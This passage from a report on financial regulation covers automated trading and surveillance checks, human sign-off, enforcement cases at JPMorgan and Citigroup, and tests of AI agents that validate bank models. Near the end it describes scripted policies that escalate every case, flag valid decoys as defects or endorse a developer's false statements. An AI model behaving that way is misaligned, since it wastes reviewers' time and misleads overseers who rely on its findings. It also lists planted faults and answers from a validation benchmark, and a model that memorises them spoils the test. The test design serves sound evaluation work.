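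An overestimate reduces the lender's protection. Suppose the software values a house at $300,000 and the lender advances 80% of that, or $240,000. If the house would really sell for $270,000, the loan is 89% of its value, and a modest fall in prices could leave the owner owing more than the house is worth. When a house is being sold, the lender can compare the estimate with the agreed price. When an owner refinances, there is no sale price to check against, so the error may stay hidden until the owner sells or defaults. The lender loses most on the few houses that the software badly overvalues, so a low average error is little reassurance.

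Six federal agencies adopted a quality-control rule for these models in 2024, and it took effect in October 2025. It applies to firms that use the models for lending on a borrower's main home, or for deciding whether to waive an appraisal on a loan that a lender plans to sell. Their controls must address five factors:

1. a high level of confidence in the estimates
2. protection against manipulation of the data
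3. avoidance of conflicts of interest
4. random sample testing and reviews
5. compliance with laws against discrimination

Congress had called for the first four in 2010, and the agencies added the fifth but set no maximum error or sample size, so each firm decides how accurate its valuations need to be. The rule took effect eight years after Freddie Mac's waivers began. Random testing is the most useful of the five for finding hidden errors, because it can reveal an overvalued house even if the borrower never misses a payment. The firm needs an independent value to compare with the software's estimate, and if the house has not sold recently, it will often have to pay an appraiser for one.

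## What trading rules require of automated checks and of the people responsible for them

A faulty stock order can trade within a fraction of a second, before anyone at the brokerage can check it. A lender that doubts a software valuation, by contrast, has time to send an appraiser to the house. American rules therefore require brokers to let software stop orders by itself, and European rules require exchanges to use software to help detect market abuse. In both cases people must review the software every year and take responsibility for it, but the rules set no limit on how often it may be wrong.

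### Two jobs for software

Software blocks bad orders before they reach the market, such as an order with a mistyped price or one that the customer can't pay for. It also searches completed activity for abuse. This includes insider dealing, which is trading on confidential information, and manipulation such as spoofing, in which a trader places large orders to move the price and cancels them before they are filled.

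People are too slow to do the first job. When the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, wrote its rule on blocking orders, it gave the example of a trading algorithm that could send more than 1,000 orders a second (SEC, 2010). If the algorithm malfunctioned for two minutes before anyone noticed, it could place 120,000 orders for an average of 300 shares at $20 a share, worth $720 million in total. A clerk who spent one second on each order would need 33 hours to read them.

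Checking every market event for abuse is too big a job for people. FINRA's software handles an average of 716 billion events a day, and reading them at one per second would take about 25 million people working eight-hour days. These readers would still miss most spoofing, because each order looks ordinary by itself and the abuse is visible only in the sequence.

### Blocking orders under Rule 15c3-5

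Before 2010, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identification code. In the most extreme form, known as "naked" access, the orders went through no checks. The broker was legally responsible for this trading but might not know about it. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, which brokers had to follow from July 2011, ended naked access.

The rule requires a broker's software to reject orders that would exceed a customer's credit limit or the broker's own capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes. The software must also reject orders that break pre-trade rules, such as a halt in trading a particular share. The SEC concluded that in fast electronic markets, effective financial controls "must be automated and applied on a pre-trade basis".

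Suppose the customer with the malfunctioning algorithm has a limit of $1 million. Each order is worth $6,000, so the software would reject the 167th, about a sixth of a second after the first. The software counts orders when they are sent, because it may be too late to act once the trades go through. Traders using some strategies cancel most of their orders, so a broker may count orders from those strategies at less than full value if a risk model supports the discount. The broker must then keep checking the model's accuracy.

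A limit on value doesn't catch every mistake. In another of the SEC's examples, someone means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so the credit limit would not detect the error. The software also has to compare the order's price with the current market price.

Brokers choose the limits themselves. The SEC requires controls that are "reasonably designed" for the broker's business and customers, and it deliberately avoided setting a single standard. Software can therefore work as its owner intended and still let a harmful order through. This happened in 2022, when part of a mistaken Citigroup order got through.

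In the earlier grid, this software belongs in the "decide" cell for single cases, because nobody has to approve the orders it passes or confirm its rejections. It has more authority than the FHA's TOTAL scorecard, which can accept borrowers but not reject them.

### The broker's control and the chief executive's certificate

The SEC gave software authority over orders but required the software to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". This means the broker's staff can monitor it as it runs and only the broker can decide to change it.

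A broker may buy the software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer whose orders the software checks. Some customers had sophisticated risk systems and wanted brokers to be able to use them, but the SEC refused because those customers would in effect be policing themselves. A broker must also investigate for itself whether a vendor's product works, and can't rely on the vendor's assurance even if the vendor is an exchange.

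The SEC made one exception after brokers pointed out that several firms often handle the same order. A broker may assign some of the regulatory checks to another registered broker that knows the end customer better. The two need a written contract, and the first broker must keep reviewing the other's work and remains responsible for the result.

The broker must review how well its controls work at least once a year and document the review. Its chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Some firms objected that this would be costly and burdensome, and others wanted a chief risk officer, a compliance officer or an outside firm to sign instead. The SEC kept the requirement because it considered the risks serious enough that a firm's most senior manager should answer for them.

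Human sign-off therefore now applies to the system rather than to each order, much as it moved from the loan to the scorecard in credit scoring. When a broker's staff passed on orders by hand, they had a chance to stop each one. Now the chief executive signs an annual certificate for software that may check millions of orders. The certificate covers the design and review of the controls, not the soundness of any order.

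### Searching for abuse under Regulation 2016/957

European surveillance law gives people a larger role in individual cases. Article 2 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* requires brokers and trading venues such as exchanges to monitor all orders and transactions and report suspicious ones to the regulator. They must also assess their systems at least once a year through an audit and an internal review. Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU.

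In Article 3, the European Commission requires systems that can analyse every transaction and order "individually and comparatively". This includes changed and cancelled orders, which contain the evidence of spoofing. The systems must produce alerts for activity that needs further analysis. Exchanges and other venues must have software that can handle algorithmic trading and replay the order book (the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell).

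The article does not explicitly require brokers to use software, but a regulator can ask a broker to show that its systems suit the scale and nature of its business, and to explain how far it has automated them. A small broker with a few trades a day could perhaps do much of the monitoring by hand, but a large one would struggle to defend that. The broker has to show that its system is appropriate and proportionate, which is easier than showing what share of abuse the system detects.

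Firms must also ensure "an appropriate level of human analysis" in monitoring orders and detecting and identifying suspicious ones. The article does not define that level. A firm would probably fall short if its software sent reports to the regulator without anyone looking at them, but it might comply if the software filtered orders and analysts read only the alerts.

The rules on delegation also keep judgement inside the firm. A broker may delegate all of its monitoring to another company in its group, but it may delegate only data analysis and the generation of alerts to an outside provider. A vendor's program can therefore find suspicious trades, but the broker has to decide which ones to report. The broker must keep enough expertise to evaluate the provider's work and have direct access to the relevant information. It remains "fully responsible" whether it delegates to a group company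 or an outside provider.

Firms must record each potentially abusive case they examine, along with their reasons for reporting it or not, and keep the record for five years. A regulator can use these records to see whether analysts dismissed alerts too easily. The records can't show what the software missed, because they include only cases that somebody examined.

### The yearly validation of trading algorithms

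A second European regulation, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, requires each firm that trades by algorithm to assess and validate its algorithms and trading systems every year, along with its arrangements for approving them and for keeping the business running if they fail. Risk-management staff write a validation report, internal audit examines it and senior management approves it. The firm must also test whether its systems could handle twice the highest volume of messages from the previous six months.

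This is close to what bank supervisors expect for models, with separate people to validate, audit and approve. But the firm does all three itself, and the regulation does not make trading conditional on a regulator approving the report.

The regulation also requires human sign-off for some individual orders. A firm's software can block an order without a person's agreement, and the firm may override the block only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Risk-management staff must verify the decision and a designated person must authorise it, so an override takes at least two people.

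The firm must check every year whether its surveillance system and settings are still adequate, including how well they limit false alarms and misses. To count the misses, someone has to examine activity that raised no alert.

### Testing an alert's threshold

One common method, which compliance staff call above-the-line and below-the-line testing, is to sample cases on either side of the threshold that triggers an alert. For example, a program might flag any account that made more than $50,000 by buying a company's shares shortly before a takeover announcement. Analysts would investigate random samples of cases just above and just below $50,000, as if every case had raised an alert.

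| Profit | Cases in a year | Cases sampled | Suspicious cases in the sample | Estimated suspicious cases in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 to $60,000 (flagged) | 200 | 50 | 5 (10%) | 20 |
| $40,000 to $50,000 (not flagged) | 600 | 100 | 4 (4%) | 24 |

In this made-up example, the program misses about 24 suspicious cases just below the threshold, more than the 20 it catches just above it. Lowering the threshold to $40,000 would catch them but add 600 alerts a year, or 25 for every suspicious case. If each alert took an analyst two hours, the change would add 1,200 hours of work a year. The test provides these numbers, but somebody at the firm has to decide whether catching the 24 cases is worth the extra work.

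The estimate is also rough. With four suspicious cases in a sample of 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.1% to 9.9% at 95% confidence, so the program might be missing anywhere from 7 to 60 cases. Even if the analysts had found none, the firm could not conclude that its threshold was low enough, because the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 18 missed cases.

The method works only near the threshold. An insider who spread the purchases over ten accounts and made $6,000 in each would be far below it. If 50,000 cases a year fall below $40,000 and analysts find nothing suspicious in a random 500 of them, there could still be about 300 suspicious cases among the 50,000. The program needs a rule that connects related accounts, because moving the threshold would be a poor way to catch this insider.

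Threshold testing also depends on the analysts' ability to recognise abuse, and it can't find trades that never entered the system, which was the problem in JPMorgan's surveillance gap. Articles 2 and 3 of Regulation 2016/957 do not require threshold testing or any other particular way of measuring misses.

### FINRA's proposal to end compulsory approval of advertising

In the United States, FINRA's Rule 2210 still normally requires a licensed supervisor, called a registered principal, to approve each piece of a broker's retail advertising before the firm uses it. This requirement covers "retail communications", which are written materials that reach more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. It exempts posts in interactive online forums and material that neither makes a recommendation nor promotes the firm.

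On 9 July 2026, FINRA (2026) proposed in Regulatory Notice 26-14 to replace this requirement. Each firm would write its own procedures to determine which kinds of communication need a principal's approval before use. It would consider factors such as the product's complexity, the qualifications of whoever prepared the material, and any history of problems. A firm that released some material without review would have to train its staff and monitor whether they followed the procedures. All communications would still have to be fair and balanced, and the firm would remain responsible for them.

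FINRA published figures from its own staff's reviews of material that firms filed with it between 2023 and 2025.

| Communications filed with FINRA | Number | Share that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| After first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| Before first use, from firms in their first year of filing | 1,295 | 69% |
| Before first use, with certain fund rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |

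A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so human supervisors should already have approved all of this material, including roughly 18,000 communications that broke the rules. That is evidence that principals often miss problems. But the figures don't give their miss rate, because nobody recorded how many faulty drafts they stopped. If principals review 1,000 drafts, of which 300 are faulty, and correct 200 before approving all 1,000, then 10% of the approved material breaks the rules and the miss rate is 33%. If only 100 drafts were faulty and the principals caught none, 10% of the approved material would still break the rules, but the miss rate would be 100%.

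None of the figures compares a principal with an AI reviewer. FINRA used them mainly to support separate changes to its filing requirements. One change would let firms publish fund rankings first and file them within ten business days. FINRA justified this by the rankings' 13% failure rate, which it considered relatively low beside the 24% for all material filed before use. But new firms account for most of that 24%, and without them the rate is about 6%, so 13% looks high. FINRA's reviews of material already in use took 15 business days on average in 2025, so with the ten days allowed for filing, a misleading ranking could be in front of investors for about five weeks before FINRA objected.

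FINRA justified ending compulsory approval partly by its staff's experience that some communications are much riskier than others. It also cited the difficulty of telling a fixed advertisement from a conversation on social media, and the speed and volume at which AI can produce material. FINRA expects the change to save firms' supervisors time and does not expect "any material loss of investor protections".

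### AI reviewers and the objections

FINRA lets firms use generative AI tools in their systems for supervising communications, "provided they are vetted, tested and monitored", but does not specify how well the tools must perform. It reported that some firms consider compulsory approval incompatible with extensive use of AI "to supervise, review or approve" retail communications. When a firm decides how to review AI-written material, it may consider the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate the AI tool. This would again move human responsibility from the individual case to the system. A principal would still help review communications, but the firm would decide which ones needed approval in advance.

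Mannello, a senior principal who supervises advertising, commented in support of the change because communications do not all carry the same risk. The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT) also supported it, and disclosed that it sells credentials and could benefit from a rule that gave weight to qualifications.

In the letter *Re: Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Gupta (2026), a model risk specialist, agreed with the proposal's direction but argued that it had missed the main issue. When a generative model drafts 10,000 messages, Gupta wrote, "reviewing any one of them is theater". Gupta wanted firms to validate the model before use instead, as bank supervisors expect for other models. Firms would test it for violations of Rule 2210, such as prohibited claims and missing risk warnings, and people independent of the business would challenge the results. A person would still review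 high-risk messages, and the firm would check samples of the rest. Gupta warned that without such requirements, firms might relabel what they already do as "risk-based".

A year earlier, before the advertising proposal, PIABA (2025), a bar association of lawyers who represent investors, had raised a more basic objection to automated supervision. In a letter about FINRA's inspections of brokers' offices, it argued that remote surveillance and technology have limits that FINRA had not fully addressed, and pointed to brokers who ran frauds from one-person offices. Software that reviews messages has a similar weakness, since it can't check a message that a broker sends through an app the firm doesn't record.

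It is unclear whether FINRA has taken the proposal further since comments closed on 11 September 2026. Any final version would need the SEC's approval. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) reported in late October that the SEC had approved a different change to Rule 2210, which will let brokers give customers projections of investment performance.

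### Necessity or proof

The rules on blocking orders and on surveillance suggest that regulators accepted automated checks because no human alternative existed, rather than because somebody had proved that the checks worked. If regulators had relied on proof, we would expect them to have asked for error rates or a comparison with human reviewers. The rules fit necessity much better, which would lead regulators to require automation wherever people could not keep up, ask for a reasonable design and make somebody answer for it. The SEC justified automatic blocking by the speed of trading, and the European Commission demanded analysis of every order, which no large exchange could do by hand.

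There was some evidence that blocking worked, since the SEC believed that most brokers already had pre-trade controls and the industry therefore had experience with them. A broker can also easily test a credit limit by sending a $2 million test order against a $1 million limit and seeing whether the software stops it. The program only compares two numbers, so a few well-chosen tests can justify considerable confidence in it, although they do not show that $1 million was the right limit. The lack of a required error rate is more worrying in surveillance, where nobody has a complete list of abuses to test the software against.

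The need for automated checks also depends on regulators' earlier choice to allow trading too fast for people to check, such as 1,000 orders a second. Regulators could have slowed trading until people could keep up, but they required software instead. The alternative to automated checks was therefore less or slower trading, and a regulator unwilling to impose either had little reason to wait for proof that the software was good.

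The argument that automated checks are necessary is weaker for advertising. Principals already approve retail communications, and half of the 593 firms that filed material with FINRA over the three years filed no more than eight items, which their supervisors could presumably read. Human review becomes impractical mainly when a firm chooses to produce thousands of messages with AI. Such a firm would lose some business by slowing down, but advertising, unlike trading, leaves time for a person to approve each message.

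Reviewing advertising is also much harder to automate reliably than enforcing a credit limit, because deciding whether a text is fair and balanced takes judgement. A few test cases would be weak evidence of how well an AI reviewer would handle the next 10,000 messages. If 1,000 of those messages broke the rules and the reviewer missed 5% of them, 50 misleading advertisements would reach customers. A firm could estimate that miss rate beforehand by planting faulty messages among good ones, which is close to the validation that Gupta proposed.

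## What failures show about automated checks and human sign-off

The trading rules don't limit how often automated checks may be wrong, so much of the public evidence about their performance comes from penalties. Three cases are well documented. Most of the orders on one exchange never reached JPMorgan's surveillance software, a Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings about a mistaken order, and human reviewers at JPMorgan approved a risk model with an arithmetic error. After these failures by both software and people, regulators demanded better automation and more human responsibility.

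### The orders JPMorgan did not monitor

In about 2014, JPMorgan's American brokerage began using another company's software to search its futures trading for spoofing and other abuse. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, later found that the bank had not set up some of the data feeds properly. As a result, according to the CFTC's *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024), between 2014 and 2021 the software did not receive billions of order messages on one American exchange, more than 99% of the total. JPMorgan said the missing messages came largely from three algorithmic trading firms that used its access to the exchange.

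The bank checked for missing data every quarter but left out the feeds that came directly from exchanges, because it assumed these were a "golden source" that needed no testing. The exchanges' records may well have been accurate, but the bank had not checked that they were arriving.

In September 2020 JPMorgan settled charges that its traders had spoofed the markets for precious metals and US Treasury futures. As part of the settlement, it told the CFTC that its systems now monitored trades on more than 40 exchanges and that it had refined its settings for detecting spoofing. By its own account, the bank did not yet know that those systems were missing some trading data. It discovered the gap in June 2021, while connecting a new exchange, and a wider review then found data missing from at least 30 trading venues. JPMorgan reported the problem to the CFTC that year and said it had fixed it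 by 2023.

In March 2024 the OCC (2024) fined the bank $250 million and the Federal Reserve fined its parent company $98.2 million. In May the CFTC imposed a $200 million penalty but let JPMorgan count $50 million of each earlier fine towards it, so the CFTC received $100 million. The other two regulators allowed no offset, so JPMorgan paid $448.2 million in total, although the announced penalties add up to $548.2 million.

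The OCC also ordered the bank to hire an independent third party to assess its surveillance, and to get the OCC's "non-objection" before adding a trading venue. In effect, the bank now needed its supervisor's agreement before taking on another data feed that might be incomplete.

The CFTC required an independent consultant too, who had to examine whether JPMorgan kept a full list of its trading venues, whether it had "effective automated data reconciliation processes", and whether its alerts were set to detect misconduct. The bank then had to write a plan to fix any problems the consultant found and report on its progress every quarter. Finally, the chief compliance officer and another senior executive had to sign a certificate describing what the bank had done. Neither regulator asked JPMorgan to have people read the trading orders.

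The CFTC did not say whether anyone had used the unmonitored orders to manipulate the market, and it didn't need to, because failing to supervise is itself a violation. It told the bank to look for misconduct in the affected trading and report any it found.

### Coverage failure

JPMorgan's fault was a failure of coverage, meaning the share of the relevant activity that a checking system receives and examines. If $c$ is the coverage and $m$ is the miss rate for the activity the system does receive, the overall miss rate is

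$$M = 1 - c\,(1-m)$$

If abuse is equally common in the covered and uncovered activity, a system that covers 1% of activity and misses 25% of the abuse there misses 99.25% of all abuse. Even if the bank tuned the software to catch every case it received, the system would still miss 99%. So the bank's work on its spoofing settings could have made almost no difference on that exchange.

A coverage failure is also hard to notice, because an exchange whose data never arrives produces no alerts, just like an exchange where everyone behaves well. Counting the exchanges monitored doesn't reveal the gap, since a bank can include an exchange in its total of 40 while receiving fewer than one in 100 of that exchange's messages.

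Yet the bank could have detected the fault without any knowledge of market abuse, by comparing the number of messages the exchange recorded with the number its software received. A planted example of spoofing would also have revealed the fault, but only if the tester had sent it through the exchange's feed. An example loaded straight into the surveillance software might well have triggered an alert, and the test would have looked successful despite missing the fault.

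Other firms besides JPMorgan have had this kind of fault. The CFTC's order cites a 2023 case in which another broker, Advantage Futures, had not ensured that its surveillance processed its customers' orders and trades. In 2022 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Citigroup's London brokerage about £12.6 million for failing to put new requirements for detecting market abuse fully into practice on time.

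Buying the software from a specialist did not reduce JPMorgan's responsibility. CFTC Commissioner Johnson (2024) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action* that relying on outside providers "offers no defense to regulatory violations". Johnson also warned that combining software from different companies raises the risk that the systems will not work together. A vendor that has tested its detection methods thoroughly may still not know whether a particular customer has connected every feed.

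### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order system cancelled any order that broke a hard limit, and the trader could not override the cancellation. If an order broke a soft limit, the system displayed a warning that the trader could dismiss.

The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index, instead of the box for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created 349 orders worth $444 billion. A price feed also happened to be down, and the system substituted a price of −1. The field the trader used to check the value therefore showed −58,000,000, which was the number they expected to see for a sale. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the amounts stopped at each stage:

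| Stage | Value stopped | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the orders | – | $444bn |
| Hard limits | $248bn | $196bn |
| Warnings the trader could dismiss | $0 | $196bn |
| Trading system rejects orders because of missing data or closed markets | $7bn | $189bn |
| Trading system suspends orders after selling begins | $163bn | About $25bn |

The warnings stopped none of the mistaken order, but automatic controls blocked about 94% of it by value. The trading software was also spreading the sales over the whole day, so Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the rest 14 minutes later. That was still 24 times the intended amount. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

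The warnings appeared in one box as a list of 711 messages, of which the trader could see 18 without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the messages concerned hard limits and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with a single click, and overrode them. One soft limit applied to the total value of the basket, but because of the broken price feed it produced only a message that the value could not be found. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, which was roughly 3,400 times what the trader meant to sell.

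Soft warnings are a weak form of human sign-off because the person who made the mistake also approves the order. By contrast, the European rules described earlier require at least two people for an override.

The automatic controls also had faults, which came from the limits people had chosen. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have stopped the whole order. London did have a hard limit of $2 billion on each share in a basket, but the 291 orders that got through averaged $674 million. Citigroup later cut this limit to $250 million.

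Another control suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error. The control suspended only eight orders that morning.

People who were supposed to monitor trading also missed the error. The team responsible was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market fell, that team was phoning Citigroup's trading desks to find out why. A third team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. The trader discovered the mistake by looking at the desk's overall position, which showed a large and growing bet against European shares when they had expected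 the opposite.

Citigroup had a similar problem earlier, in May 2018, when a client asked it to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, which should have left the bank with no position. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff saw the alert for the buy order and resubmitted part of that order, but found the alert for the sell order only after the closing auction had ended. The system did not rank alerts by value or link related orders, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

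A month later, internal auditors tested 19 controls in the business that would make the 2022 error. They judged that all 19 operated effectively but four were badly designed, and rated the controls 79% effective overall. A score like this gives a trivial control the same weight as one that could stop a $444 billion mistake. The PRA and Citigroup's own auditors and risk staff kept finding weaknesses in the bank's trading controls. The bank fixed most of them, but in 2022 London still had no limit on the total value of a basket.

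In May 2024 the FCA fined the brokerage £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling early. In July 2022 the PRA had also required a review by an outside expert. It criticised the bank for testing each system separately without following an order through all of them. As with the untested feeds at JPMorgan, this left the connections between systems unchecked.

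### The risk model JPMorgan approved in 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare cash, also held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out if companies default. In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its limit on value at risk, an estimate of the most it could lose on all but the worst days. The office had a new model that would give a lower figure, but the bank's rules required a separate group of experts to approve it first.

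JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update*, a set of slides from 2012, calls the group that approved the model the "independent Model Review Group". The group approved it at the end of January, nine months after American supervisors issued their guidance on effective challenge. According to the Senate subcommittee that later investigated, the office's value at risk immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million. That brought the bank back within its limit without the office selling anything.

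The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff had to copy data from one to the next by hand. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of its old and new values. It divided by their sum instead, according to the New Statesman, which quoted the bank's full 2013 report. If a rate rises from 1.00 to 1.10, the correct calculation gives 0.10/1.05, or 9.5%, while the spreadsheet gives 0.10/2.10, or 4.8%. The error halved every change, which made the market look less volatile than it was and lowered the estimate of risk.

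The reviewers had noticed some of the model's problems. They called the manual process error-prone and approved the model on condition that the office automate that process, but nobody checked whether it did. They had also accepted limited backtesting. The bank's report found that staff in the office had pressed for a quick decision because of the breached limit, and that the pressure may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the flaws.

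The bank found the errors in early May, after the portfolio had started to lose heavily, and went back to the old model. The losses eventually reached at least $6.2 billion. The faulty model removed one of the warnings, but it did not cause the losses by itself. Traders had built up the positions, and managers had tolerated breaches of other risk limits.

In January 2013 the OCC and the Federal Reserve ordered JPMorgan to improve its risk management, including how it approved models. That September, four American and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million in total for failures connected with the losses.

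Backtesting would have been a slow way to find the error. If the mistake had halved the whole value-at-risk figure and results followed a normal distribution, losses would have exceeded that figure on about 12% of days instead of 1%. The bank would have needed about two months, on average, to record the five exceptions that take a model out of the green zone. Someone could have found the mistake in a minute by entering 1.00 and 1.10 in the spreadsheet and comparing the result with a hand calculation.

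### Whether the other kind of check would have helped

An automated test with known answers would probably have caught the spreadsheet error, because a manager's wish for a quick result doesn't make such a test less thorough. But the Model Review Group also had to judge whether the model suited such a large and unusual portfolio, and whether the bank could rely on staff copying data by hand. The reviewers judged the second question sensibly but approved the model anyway. They needed enough standing in the bank to refuse approval until the office had automated the process, rather than more technical skill.

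A human signature on an automated check is useful only if the signer has evidence of what the check covers. Adding one to JPMorgan's surveillance would have done little good. The bank had in effect already given one in 2020, when it assured the CFTC that its systems monitored more than 40 exchanges. Whoever approved that statement had no figure for the share of messages the systems received, so a more senior signatory would have known no more.

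Citigroup's case gives the clearest support for letting software decide. A hard limit on the value of the basket would have prevented the whole incident, and wrongly blocking a genuine $4 billion order would only have delayed the trade. Still, the trader found the mistake by noticing a position that made no sense, after clicking through 711 warnings a few minutes earlier. This suggests that how a system presents information matters as much as whether a human is present.

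### Failures that leave no record

These cases can't show whether human or automated checks are more likely to fail. Suppose 1,000 firms rely on automated surveillance and 2% of them have a serious failure, while 100 firms rely on people and 10% of them do. The public record would contain 20 automated failures and 10 human ones, although the human checks were five times as likely to fail. To compare failure rates, a regulator would need to know how many firms used each method and how many of those had no failure, but enforcement orders don't contain that information.

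The public record also leaves out failures that nobody notices. JPMorgan found its missing data seven years after the gap began, and only because it was connecting another exchange. Citigroup's mistake moved share prices across Europe, but a trader who sold $80 million of shares instead of $58 million might have corrected the position quietly. If the credit derivatives had made money in 2012, JPMorgan would have had little reason to reopen the spreadsheets.

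Successful checks are just as hard to count, because regulators don't publish orders about losses that didn't happen. Citigroup's hard limits may have stopped hundreds of smaller typing errors before 2022, and the Model Review Group may have rejected several bad models.

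## What experiments show about AI agents that validate bank models

Unlike enforcement orders, an experiment can show how often checks fail, provided the tester plants a known number of faults. Little evidence of this kind exists for AI agents that validate bank models. Researchers at one lender built a team of agents but did not measure what the agents missed. Ahmadi Achachlouei has designed a way to measure this but has not yet tested an agent. The closest results come from tests of language models that reviewed trading strategies and scientific data. Some caught faults that software with fixed rules missed, but they often flagged correct work too.

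Banks themselves are cautious. According to *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*, almost one-third of the 44 banks in Risk.net's 2026 survey had partly automated the testing of generative AI models, but few relied on a language model's verdicts for sign-off without human review. In a 2026 survey by the industry association ProSight, only 11% of respondents said their institution used agentic AI for any purpose.

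### A crew of validation agents

Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025), in *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services*, described two teams of agents, which they called crews. The three worked at Discover Financial Services, an American card company, but used only public data. One crew built credit and fraud models, and the other validated them with six agents:

- The documentation checker compared the first crew's write-up with a modelling guide.
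- The replication agent trained the same model again and compared the results.
- The conceptual soundness agent examined the model's assumptions and most important inputs.
- The outcome analyser altered the test data and measured how much worse the model performed.
- The judge reviewed the other agents' work and advised the person in charge.
- The writer drafted the report.

A person chose which agent to run, gave it instructions and helped it correct errors. Okpala and colleagues estimated a 1–10% chance that an output would not match expectations, but did not explain where the figure came from. They also checked every output themselves, partly by running the code separately, so the agents assisted people and did not make any decisions.

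The results are weak evidence about the quality of the validation. On a set of 32,581 loans, the outcome analyser replaced the numerical inputs with random values, and the model's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 79.1%. Almost any model would do worse on this test, because a borrower with a made-up income still has their original repayment record. Without a standard for how large a fall is acceptable, the test can't separate a good model from a bad one.

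Another model, for approving credit cards, scored about 99.9% on several measures, and one of its most important inputs was whether the applicant had a work phone. A human validator would normally suspect that such a score came from a mistake, such as including the answer in the inputs. Okpala and colleagues took the model's steady results on altered data as a sign that it had captured the patterns well.

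They compared the model-building crew with solutions on Kaggle, a data science website, and with software that builds models automatically, but they did not compare the validation crew with human validators or an ordinary automated workflow. A fixed script could also retrain a model with known settings or alter its test data, so the experiment doesn't show what the agents added. The language models were far weaker than those available in late 2026, so newer agents might do better.

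### Separating the agent from ordinary automation

Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes comparing three arrangements, or arms, to fill this gap:

1. current practice, in which people do much of the validation by hand
2. a fixed workflow that runs mandatory tests and keeps records without using a language model
3. the same fixed workflow plus one task for an agent, such as reviewing the developer's documents

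The fixed workflow could save a lot of time without an agent. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that automation can cut validation time by 30–50%, but does not explain how McKinsey measured this. Suppose a validation takes 200 hours by hand, the fixed workflow cuts it to 120, and adding an agent cuts it to 110. A bank that compared the agent-assisted workflow only with manual work would credit the agent with saving 90 hours, although the fixed workflow had saved 80 of them.

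That mistake could lead the bank to buy an agent that loses money. In Ahmadi Achachlouei's protocol, the average number of staff hours the agent saves on each validation must exceed

$$h^* = \frac{C/N + c}{r}$$

Here $C$ is the fixed cost of adding the agent, $N$ is the number of validations, $c$ is the extra cost of each one apart from labour, and $r$ is the cost of an hour of staff time. With a fixed cost of $100,000, an extra cost of $100 per validation and staff time at $150 an hour, the agent must save 14 hours per validation to break even over 50 validations, or 67 hours per validation over ten. An agent that saved 10 hours per validation would fail in both cases, but one credited with 90 would seem to pass. The calculation must also subtract the time people spend checking and correcting the agent's work from the hours saved.

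Likewise, an agent earns credit for detecting a fault only if the fixed workflow has not already reported it. If the agent explains a known fault well, any benefit counts as hours saved.

### Two of the six scorecards

Ahmadi Achachlouei prepared six versions of the artificial scorecard and planted five faults across four of them. The fixed workflow reports the wrong weight, the misplaced applicant at exactly 0.8, and the lack of a test for that value. It misses the other two faults, which are the segment with more defaults than expected and a fault in the version labelled Q861.

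In Q861, a validator has to notice that the developer's study of one characteristic lacks a necessary table. The study counts the cases in each district, but it doesn't show how different groups of people are spread across the districts or how using the characteristic would change who gets a loan. Suppose two districts have 500 applicants each. Using the district might do little harm if both have the same mix of people, but if one is almost entirely minority, the scorecard could end up treating applicants differently by race. The district totals would be the same in both cases.

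The other example, Q926, has no fault. The deployed scorecard contains three decoys, which are differences from the specification that are valid and equivalent to the original. A validator that reports them as defects wastes the developers' time, and a test containing only faulty scorecards would never reveal these false alarms.

### Four flawed policies with the same score

Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote five scripted policies, each designed to behave in a known way, and tested whether the scoring method would tell them apart. The policies are fixed rules for producing answers, not AI agents.

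| Policy | What it does | Cases right | Faults found | Faults the workflow missed | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Gives the correct answers written in advance | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Parrot | Repeats the fixed workflow's report | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Escalate-all | Also asks for more evidence and escalates every case | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
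| Decoy flagger | Also reports harmless differences as defects | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | False alarms on 9 of 14 decoys |
| Anchored | Also adopts the developer's statements | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Endorses all 3 false statements |

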